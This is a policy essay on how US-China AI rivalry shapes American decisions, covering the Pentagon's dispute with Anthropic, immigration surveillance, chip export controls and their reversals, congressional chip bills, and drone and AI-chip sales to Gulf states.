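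Neither Trump's nor Hegseth's announcement mentions China, a race or any foreign enemy. Trump objected to a "radical left, woke company" dictating how the military fights, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over operations. The passages the court quotes from the Pentagon's later four-page justification concern Anthropic's contract terms, its conduct in the negotiations and the danger that it might tamper with its models. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, states the government's position that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

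Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a serious argument that officials accountable to voters should set the terms of war, and that a supplier can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. A company's conscience is a poor substitute for legislation, and another company might use the same veto to block something most voters want. This argument justifies choosing another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do, but not forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

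Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges declined to suspend it. In an order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they wrote that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they were reluctant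 to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (with Iran).

On September 25 the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security tasks. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems for now. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

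A government guided mainly by the race with China would have hesitated to ban Anthropic, one of its best AI suppliers. When officials did think about foreign threats, they went back to the company. By April they were discussing how to use its Mythos model for cyber defence, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying it. In this dispute, rivalry gave the government a reason to compromise, but the president's wish for undivided control made compromise harder.

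Rivalry contributed less directly, through the law that Hegseth used. In 2010, Congress wrote the law now at issue in California when it worried that a globalised supply chain exposed the Pentagon to attack. The department's instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Hegseth used the law against an American company over a contract. Officials can use powers granted against foreign enemies for other purposes, however they frame their actions.

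Anthropic made the contrast argument. Amodei wrote that a few uses of AI can damage rather than protect democratic values, and in a January essay he called for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies. He also wants America to stay ahead of China, so he evidently doesn't think competing with an authoritarian state requires adopting its methods. He did not persuade the administration, which extended its position to other suppliers in the June memorandum by barring them from disabling systems the military depends on. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, agencies must also end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, and the Pentagon will soon revise its main policy on autonomous weapons.

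### Surveillance in immigration enforcement

Immigration enforcement is the hardest case to explain if rivalry is the main cause of domestic surveillance. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. Two months later the news site 404 Media revealed that ICE officers were using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people from a picture of their face. Axios had reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas.

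The administration justified the ICE systems by pointing to illegal immigration and crime, and the visa searches by pointing to terrorism and antisemitism. It did not need to cite rivalry with China. The visa searches come close to a use on the 2024 list, tracking people solely because of protected speech. The list was still in force at the time, but it may not have applied because it covered only AI in national security systems. Either way, a wish to look different from China did not prevent the searches.

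American surveillance had grown before without a great-power rival. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk, which officials justified by citing the threat of terrorism. Congress ended that programme in 2015, two years before the White House announced the return of great-power competition.

Rivalry may still contribute indirectly to domestic AI use, through the companies that sell the tools. Companies such as Palantir gain money and political support as defence suppliers, which could help them build products for the US immigration police (ICE). But ICE was already a Palantir customer before 2017, so the company did not need the new rivalry to enter that market.

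### What drives surveillance in China

China's domestic surveillance is also driven more by internal control than by rivalry with the United States. According to CSET, Chinese authorities see automated mass surveillance as a way to keep the Communist Party in power. The timing supports this, because China began building its national camera network in the mid-2000s and launched its "Strike Hard" campaign in Xinjiang in 2014, in the name of fighting terrorism, well before the US government described the relationship as a great-power contest.

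Purchasing records are better evidence of a government's motives than its official statements, which outsiders have good reason to distrust. Yang and three other economists found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after protests in their area. If competition with America were the main motive, it is not obvious why purchases would follow local unrest.

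Rivalry with the United States does contribute to China's use of AI for surveillance and war. In 2023, as relations with Washington worsened, China broadened its legal definition of espionage, which gave its security services more grounds to investigate people with foreign contacts. The Chinese army's interest in AI is also largely a response to American military power. Police data helps Chinese companies build better facial recognition, so a system meant to control the population also makes those companies more competitive. That commercial benefit worries Americans who fear a data gap, but Beijing would have strong reasons to keep the cameras without it.

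## Chip sales to China: two policies from one goal

In January 2026 the White House and Congress were fighting over whether Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip, and both sides said they wanted to beat China. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had sponsored a bill to give Congress a say over such sales. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) quotes his warning that with free access to Nvidia's chips, the Chinese Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". ArcaMax reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post on X complaining that Mast's bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China".

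Both men used the rivalry framing but drew opposite conclusions from it. An official who believes that America must win also needs a view of what winning would mean before deciding whether to approve the sale.

### What counts as winning

If the winner is whoever first builds AI with some decisive capability, the sensible policy is a denial strategy, or trying to stay ahead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking tools from the rival. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out this policy in a September 2022 speech. Washington had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan said this was no longer enough for technologies such as advanced chips, where America "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

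Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best case for denying China chips in a January 2025 essay. He expected AI that outperforms almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, and thought it could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that both countries would have such AI if China could get millions of chips, but that otherwise only America and its allies would have it, at least for a while, and could use it to extend their lead. He also answered people who pointed to good Chinese models trained on few chips. He said a more efficient training method helps everyone who learns of it, and helps the country with more chips most.

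If winning means that the world runs on American technology, the goal leads instead to a diffusion strategy, in which America tries to stay ahead by selling its chips, models and standards as widely as possible. Sacks measured the race by market share. In his view, America will have lost if Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models are everywhere in five years.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping Nvidia out of China would strengthen Huawei. Developers write software for a particular maker's chips, and most now use Nvidia's programming tools. By Huang's count, about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they have to work on Huawei's chips, they will improve the software for those chips, and Huawei will have a protected home market from which to start exporting. Sales to China also help pay for Nvidia's next chip. In April 2026, Huang called conceding the Chinese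 market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would use them. These interests are a reason to check their arguments, but they don't show which one is wrong.

Much of the disagreement is about the pace of AI rather than about China. A chip sold today is useful at once and for years afterward, while the benefit of keeping Chinese developers on American tools builds up slowly. Anyone who expects decisive AI within two or three years should therefore refuse the sale, even if Huang is right about markets, while those who expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, should worry more about Huawei.

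The diffusion argument is also incomplete, because "American technology" includes both chips and models. A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia's chips and then give the model away worldwide, so the chip sale helps Nvidia but hurts American model developers. Nvidia's programming tools may keep Chinese engineers buying its chips, but they don't keep anyone using American models.

### From one chip limit to a worldwide rule

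On October 7, 2022, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, required a licence, which it would normally refuse, to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. The limits covered Nvidia's best products, the A100 and H100. The rule also restricted the machines and American staff that Chinese factories needed to make advanced chips. BIS said China was using advanced computing to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses.

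Nvidia slowed the connection between chips and sold China the A800 and H800, which could still calculate as fast as the originals. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection limit with one on "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip performs per second (in trillions) multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main limit was 4,800, and an H100 scores about 15,800. A second test, performance relative to the chip's area, stopped buyers from combining many small chips to get around the first. BIS also required licences for around 40 more countries and for the foreign branches of Chinese companies. BIS said it wanted to close loopholes, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said it would probably update the rule at least once a year.

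Nvidia adapted again with the H20, which scored about 2,370, just under a second limit of 2,400 that applied to some less powerful chips. But the chip's fast memory made it good at running already trained models.

The December 2024 rule targeted China's ability to make such chips itself. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, and 24 more types of chipmaking machine, and it also added 140 companies to the Entity List. BIS said it wanted to slow China's production of advanced chips that the Chinese military could use.

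In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered chip sales to the whole world. Eighteen close partners could buy almost freely, China and other adversaries could buy almost nothing, and most other countries faced caps. The rule also introduced the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. It combined both strategies. Friendly countries would get American chips on American terms, and Chinese companies would have fewer places from which to smuggle or rent them.

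Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The replacement appeared 18 months later. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

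### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025, during the tariff war, the administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the administration said it would grant the licences.

Huang had lobbied hard for the reversal, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave two other reasons. He said America was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, a crude version of the diffusion argument. He also said the sales were part of a deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. This second reason doesn't depend on any view about how to win an AI race. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

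Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had insulted Chinese leaders, so the way he defended the policy may have helped to defeat it.

Trump went further after meeting Xi Jinping that autumn. In December he said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high as the H20 on the BIS measure. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications one by one. Sellers had to show that American customers would not face shortages, and they could send China no more than half the volume they sold in the United States. An independent laboratory in America had to test the chips, and each Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers.

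The US government also took 25% of the chips' value. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collected the money as an import tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained barred from sale to China. Trump in effect returned to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022. His policy is a compromise between denial and diffusion, and it makes sense only if a one-generation lead is safe.

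The department approved sales quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. On November 19, Mast used the Export Control Reform Act to publish the licence records, as announced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). They showed approvals for nearly 900,000 chips in six months. Some were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Some of the companies dispute the allegation, but a department practising restraint would have been expected to refuse listed companies first.

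Few of the chips arrived, mainly because of Beijing. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, China began issuing its own import licences case by case in August and required companies to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25, but in mid-November it said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them (figures from AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

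China's import limits expose a weakness in the diffusion strategy, which can keep China dependent on American technology only if China agrees to buy it. Beijing wants to reduce that dependence. When American officials describe the sales as a way to maintain it, they give Chinese officials a good reason to refuse.

### Megaspeed and the rule of November 2026

The rules on physical exports did not prevent Chinese companies from renting computing power on American chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, offered this service and bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American officials suspected it of also diverting some of the chips to China, which Megaspeed denies.

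The investigation of Megaspeed moved slowly. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to an official timeline in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A month later Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. But the Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which it could have done without a conviction.

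On November 13, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed "for months", as had the State and Defense departments, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). He added that any leakage of chips gave China an advantage in the AI race, according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026).

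Trump explained the disagreement differently on November 16. He suggested that Lutnick may have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. He said one side "wants to be friendly with China and one wants to have a blowup", and that both views were acceptable. He described the choice as one about diplomatic relations and did not connect either option to who would win at AI.

On the same day, as Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, BIS released its most far-reaching chip rule since January 2025. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes the main changes:

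- Exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting conditions.
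- Contract chipmakers have fewer ways to show that a customer's chip falls outside the controls.
- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, is formally gone.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s, at one data centre or a linked group of them. By comparison, the same department had approved nearly 900,000 chips for direct sale to China. The two policies are formally compatible, since both require licences, but it is hard to see how they follow from a single theory of how to win.

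Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The department exempted the systems that run online shops and social networks, because it sees less danger in them. BIS put the rule into force without first asking for comments, under a procedure that agencies often reserve for emergencies (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

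*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) committed the agency to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" and to keeping that technology from threatening national security. The agency also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation.

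Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect. Four days later, hours after Nvidia's board brought Huang back, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other entities to the Entity List. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

### What moved the rules

The administration called AI a race throughout 2025 and 2026, while its chip policy kept changing direction. Relations with Beijing changed too:

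| Date | Relations with Beijing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Tariff war | H20 sales need a licence and stop |
| July 2025 | Truce, with talks over magnets | H20 sales may resume |
| September 2025 | Uneasy truce | Entity List extended to subsidiaries that listed companies own by half or more |
| November–December 2025 | New truce after a Trump–Xi summit | Subsidiary rule suspended for a year, H200 sales promised |
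| November 2026 | Warm, with a third summit that year | New limits on remote access and five countries |

Until the end of 2025, Washington loosened its rules when relations improved and tightened them when relations were poor. The loosening seems to have come from bargaining rather than warmer feelings. Lutnick tied H20 sales to magnets, and Washington suspended the subsidiary rule in a truce under which China suspended its sweeping rare-earth controls. Beijing had announced those controls ten days after the subsidiary rule appeared, so in that case the rule probably worsened relations rather than resulting from poor ones.

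November 2026 breaks the pattern, because Washington had tightened its export controls just as relations were at their warmest. Trump and Xi had met in September and agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi greeted Trump at the airport, a rare honour, but Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips was unresolved.

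The rule could still have been a bargaining move. Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before other high-level meetings, and the two governments had until January 10 to extend their trade truce. But a threat is usually more useful in a negotiation than a rule already in force. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, as saying that officials in Beijing blamed divisions inside the administration. That fits the agency's remark about who wrote the rule.

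The scandal better explains the rule's timing. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Nvidia and Huang had been "key drivers" of the case for selling to China, and that the revelations had cast doubt on it. But the scandal cannot explain the rule's contents. The rule is 132 pages long, so officials must have done most of the work before Huang resigned, and the House had already passed a bill on remote access. The scandal probably ended a deadlock between departments by making Commerce's caution look like negligence.

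Revenue was a strong motive for Nvidia but a weak one for the government. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, which is less than the federal government spends in an hour. The payment was more useful as a political argument, since it let Trump present a concession to China and Nvidia as income for taxpayers.

The race framing did not decide these changes, but it may have affected how officials responded to events. Misconduct at one company led to licence requirements for five countries partly because officials already saw each diverted chip as a Chinese gain in the race. The framing may also be why Commerce did not cite the fragile truce, a respectable reason for holding back on Megaspeed. Trump gave that reason on the department's behalf, while Commerce's joint statement with the Justice Department listed investigative steps.

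### The small yard

Sullivan had promised both a large lead and restraint in using export controls. His slogan was "small yard, high fence", meaning that America would guard a few technologies very closely and leave the rest of trade alone. In April 2023 he said that controls would remain "narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance".

The export controls have expanded since 2022, when the chip rule applied to China. By 2024 BIS had added dozens of countries, memory, more chipmaking machines and well over a hundred companies, and in 2026 it added rented computing power. Some of this expansion is consistent with the promise of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. The A800 and the rented data centre both gave Chinese companies what the 2022 rule was supposed to deny them, so closing those gaps made the original controls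 stricter without widening their scope.

A fixed performance limit is harder to defend, because chips keep improving. In 2022 only top data-centre chips exceeded the BIS limit. The 2023 version also covered the RTX 4090, an Nvidia graphics card sold for video games. Unless officials raise such a limit regularly, it will cover more ordinary products each year.

The stated purpose of the controls has changed most. In 2022 BIS gave Chinese weapons, military planning and repression as examples of what it wanted to prevent. The aim of the November 2026 rule is to undermine the ability of companies from China and other embargoed countries to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI is the administration's term for AI). That purpose covers even a Chinese company that wants to train a model for hospitals or schools. BIS's announcement of the rule cites only national security, not human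 rights, so preventing misuse has become a less visible reason for the controls as the wish to stay ahead has grown.

Supporters of the controls can reply that the most capable models have military uses whoever trains them. The ability of Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks is good evidence for this. But if any advanced AI could shift the military balance, so could anything needed to build it, which leaves no natural limit on what to control. The concern about relative gains that Grieco described would justify restricting almost any item that helps Chinese AI companies.

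BIS has also withdrawn the worldwide caps and the control on model weights, neither of which took full effect. It exempted shopping and social media systems and allowed sales of the H200. The controls therefore cover more than Sullivan described, but less than his own administration proposed in January 2025. The promise of narrow controls held fairly well for ordinary trade, most of which still needs no licence, but not for the controls' purpose, which moved from stopping military uses to slowing Chinese AI in general.

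### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have mostly favoured denying China the chips. After a classified briefing in April 2026, Mast and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, said export controls had strengthened America's position in "the AI Arms Race" and called for an end to Beijing's access to American and allied technology (House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026)).

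Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump announced the H200 sales. The bill borrowed from the rules on arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before letting an adversary buy any chip at least as capable as the H20, and lawmakers would have 30 days to respond, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The bill would also write existing performance limits into law, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* explains. The SAFE Chips Act, proposed earlier that month, also aimed to curb shipments of advanced AI chips to adversaries.

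Opponents of Mast's bill attacked its supporters' loyalty as well as its effects. The post that Sacks endorsed claimed that "Never Trumpers" and former Democratic staff were behind the bill, and it singled out Amodei. *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* cites one person who said this campaign had improved the bill's chances. The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on January 21, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). A Republican-led committee had opposed a Republican White House, and both could claim to be tough on China.

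Two other bills joined it. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department track chips to make sure they stay where their buyers said they would be. When his committee approved it in March, Mast said it was "about winning the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*). The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt America's limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. In July lawmakers moved to attach all three to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

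On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Huang testified before his committee the same day. The negotiated text, released on December 8, contains all three bills, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to hold final votes.

Public opinion leans the same way. In a Reagan Institute survey published on December 3, 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The question did not mention any cost to American companies or the risk that China would retaliate.

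The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but leave H200 sales to case-by-case decisions, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). These restrictions fall well short of Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible". If passed, the act would write Trump's one-generation gap into law, and a later president could not decide alone to sell China better chips while the ban was in force.

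## Sales to other countries and the claim that China will supply them anyway

Officials who want to sell a sensitive technology often say that refusing would be pointless because China would sell it instead. This foreign availability argument is the most direct way for rivalry to weaken restraint in selling, because an official who accepts it no longer has to ask what the buyer will do with the product. Jensen Huang used a version of it to defend chip sales to China itself, but it is stronger for countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which can choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

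### What has to be true

American export rules include a test for part of this argument. The Commerce Department may loosen a national-security control if it finds that buyers can get a comparable product abroad in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. That test covers only what other countries can supply, and the full argument also depends on three other claims.

| Claim | How to check it |
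|---|---|
| China can supply an equal product | Compare performance, output and repair records |
| The buyer would take it | See what buyers did after earlier American refusals |
| Selling buys influence over how the buyer uses it | Look for contract terms, inspections and cases where the seller stopped a misuse |
| America's refusal has no value as an example | See whether other sellers followed earlier refusals |

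Refusing a sale can prevent much of the abuse even if China would probably supply the buyer instead. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance the buyer turns to China, and that the Chinese product would enable 80% as much abuse as the American one. Refusing then prevents 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%, of the abuse. Selling does less harm only if American conditions on the sale would prevent more than that. Someone who says "China will sell it anyway" in effect assumes both figures are 100%, which makes even a very weak condition look better than refusing.

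The calculation leaves out money, jobs and diplomatic goodwill, which are real reasons to sell. It also leaves out complicity. Some people think a government should not help with repression even if refusing changes nothing, and evidence about Chinese supply will not persuade them otherwise.

### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary agreement from 1987 with 35 member countries. Members apply a "strong presumption" against exporting systems that exceed a range of 300 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The founders were worried about missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction, but large drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper exceed the same limits. For years the United States sold armed drones only to a few close allies.

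China never joined the regime, and buyers did take Chinese drones when they couldn't get American ones. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks arms transfers, counted 282 Chinese combat drones delivered to 17 countries in roughly the decade to 2022. America delivered 12, all to Britain and France. The Washington Institute, a think tank that welcomed looser American rules, argues that China, Turkey and others "had no such scruples" and used the gap to expand their sales and influence.

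The Chinese drones were not equal to the American ones, though. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that only one of Iraq's more than ten Chinese CH-4s was fully fit for missions, and Jordan put its own CH-4s up for sale the same year. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 was a more serious competitor, and it did well in Azerbaijan's 2020 war with Armenia. Turkey belongs to both NATO and the MTCR, and the TB2's payload is too small for the MTCR's strict limit to apply, so some of the competition came from an ally working within the rules.

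In July 2020 the first Trump administration stopped applying the strong presumption to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour. The White House said the old standards gave an unfair advantage to countries outside the regime, hurt American industry and left partners with inferior equipment. The second Trump administration went further in September 2025, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio approved a policy that treats large drones like F-16 fighter jets instead of missiles, according to Reuters (2025). An official said the change would make America "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The State Department also told Congress that the policy would open new markets.

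The sales that followed the 2020 change don't fit well with the argument that China would otherwise have supplied the buyers. That November the administration proposed selling the UAE up to 18 armed MQ-9Bs, along with F-35 jets. The UAE suspended the talks a year later over American conditions, while Washington was also pressing it to remove Huawei from its phone network. Taiwan got approval for four drones and India agreed to buy 31. Neither would have bought combat drones from China, so although the 2020 change may have been good policy for those two buyers, it didn't keep China out of a market.

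Saudi Arabia is a better example. It already flew Chinese drones, and in 2023 it ordered Turkey's large Akıncı. The 2025 change opened the way for its request for more than 100 MQ-9s. An American refusal would have done little to stop Saudi Arabia from getting armed drones, though it might have stopped it from getting the best ones.

It is less clear that selling would give Washington influence over how the Saudis use what they buy. DroneXL (2025), a trade publication, reported that officials would keep vetting sales for end use and human rights. But the war in Yemen, where the Saudi-led coalition killed many civilians with American bombs, gives little reason for confidence. President Obama blocked a sale of guided munitions in 2016, Trump revived it in 2017, and Biden restricted sales of offensive weapons in 2021 and lifted the restriction in 2024. In 2022 Congress's auditors found that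 the Pentagon and the State Department had not fully determined how much American support had contributed to civilian harm.

The claim that China will supply buyers anyway undercuts the argument that sales give the United States influence, because a buyer that can easily switch to China has little reason to accept American conditions. If the buyer can't switch, refusing to sell would have kept the technology out of its hands. Supporters can rightly reply that influence grows after the sale, because an air force that flies Reapers needs American parts and software. But that influence depends on a credible threat to cut off supplies, and officials who fear losing the customer to China will hesitate to make one.

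America's example probably matters little to Beijing, which was selling drones while Washington held back. It matters more to the other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which include Russia. If one member decides on its own that a drone is an aircraft, others can reinterpret the rules to suit products they want to sell.

Rivalry has also led Washington to withhold drones. Kuramitsu notes that it refused to send Ukraine large drones for fear that advanced technology would fall into enemy hands.

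### AI chips for the Gulf

China was much less able to replace American AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would stay in China. Bloomberg reported a month later that Huawei was offering customers in the Gulf and Thailand only a few thousand chips of an older model. Huawei has probably increased its output since, but one American deal with Qatar, announced in November 2026, covers up to 300,000 advanced chips.

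A Gulf government can also use technology from both the United States and China. Späth argues that almost no state can control every layer of AI, so governments try to choose and diversify the foreign suppliers they depend on. A country could train models on American chips, use free Chinese models and buy cameras from whoever is cheapest. If the United States refused to sell it chips, it would then be denying the country the part that China is least able to replace.

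The best evidence that a sale can bring influence comes from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. In 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it after G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments. *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race* (Carchidi and Soliman, 2024) describes the partnership as part of an effort to draw the UAE out of China's technological orbit. But this influence was over the company's ties to China, not over how the UAE's security services use AI.

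The later government approvals have the same emphasis. The table draws on the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

| Decision | Published conditions | Main reasons given |
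|---|---|---|
| November 2025: G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain may each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips | Security and reporting requirements | American dominance in AI, partnership agreements |
| July 2026: the UAE government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies no longer need licences | Only approved recipients qualify, and approval for G42 and Core42 expires in April 2027 unless BIS extends it | Cooperation against Iran, trade, investment |
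| November 2026: Qatar may receive up to 300,000 chips through 2028, two thirds of them for American companies' data centres | Physical and remote security, checks on customers | American leadership in AI, exports, investment |

None of these published conditions mentions human rights, although Washington had set such a condition before. Its guidelines for a scheme that pre-approves foreign data centres require "a credible plan to or demonstrated track record of respecting human rights", and CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* still listed that wording in August 2026. The UAE rule created a separate route, under which officials review American security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's compliance record. They could consider human rights as part of foreign policy, but the rule does not require them to.

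The omission matters because the approved recipients include every UAE government agency and the armed forces. Under certain conditions, they may also receive some goods that the United States restricts for "crime control", a category that is largely police equipment. The UAE has spied on dissidents, and UN experts have examined credible allegations that it armed one side in Sudan's civil war, which it denies.

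Fear of Chinese supply doesn't explain the UAE rule well. BIS praised the UAE's role in "Operation Epic Fury", the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, and valued its investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. It never argued that the UAE would otherwise buy from Huawei. Concern about China had instead weighed against exports to the UAE. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that G42's earlier licences were contentious partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. The article also reports that the UAE became the only country in its new export group that doesn't belong to the multilateral control regimes.

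Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that the Trump family's financial interests were another motive for the rule. She said that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. This doesn't prove that the investment influenced the rule, and the war with Iran would have been a strong reason for it anyway. But both explanations are better supported than fear of losing the customer to China.

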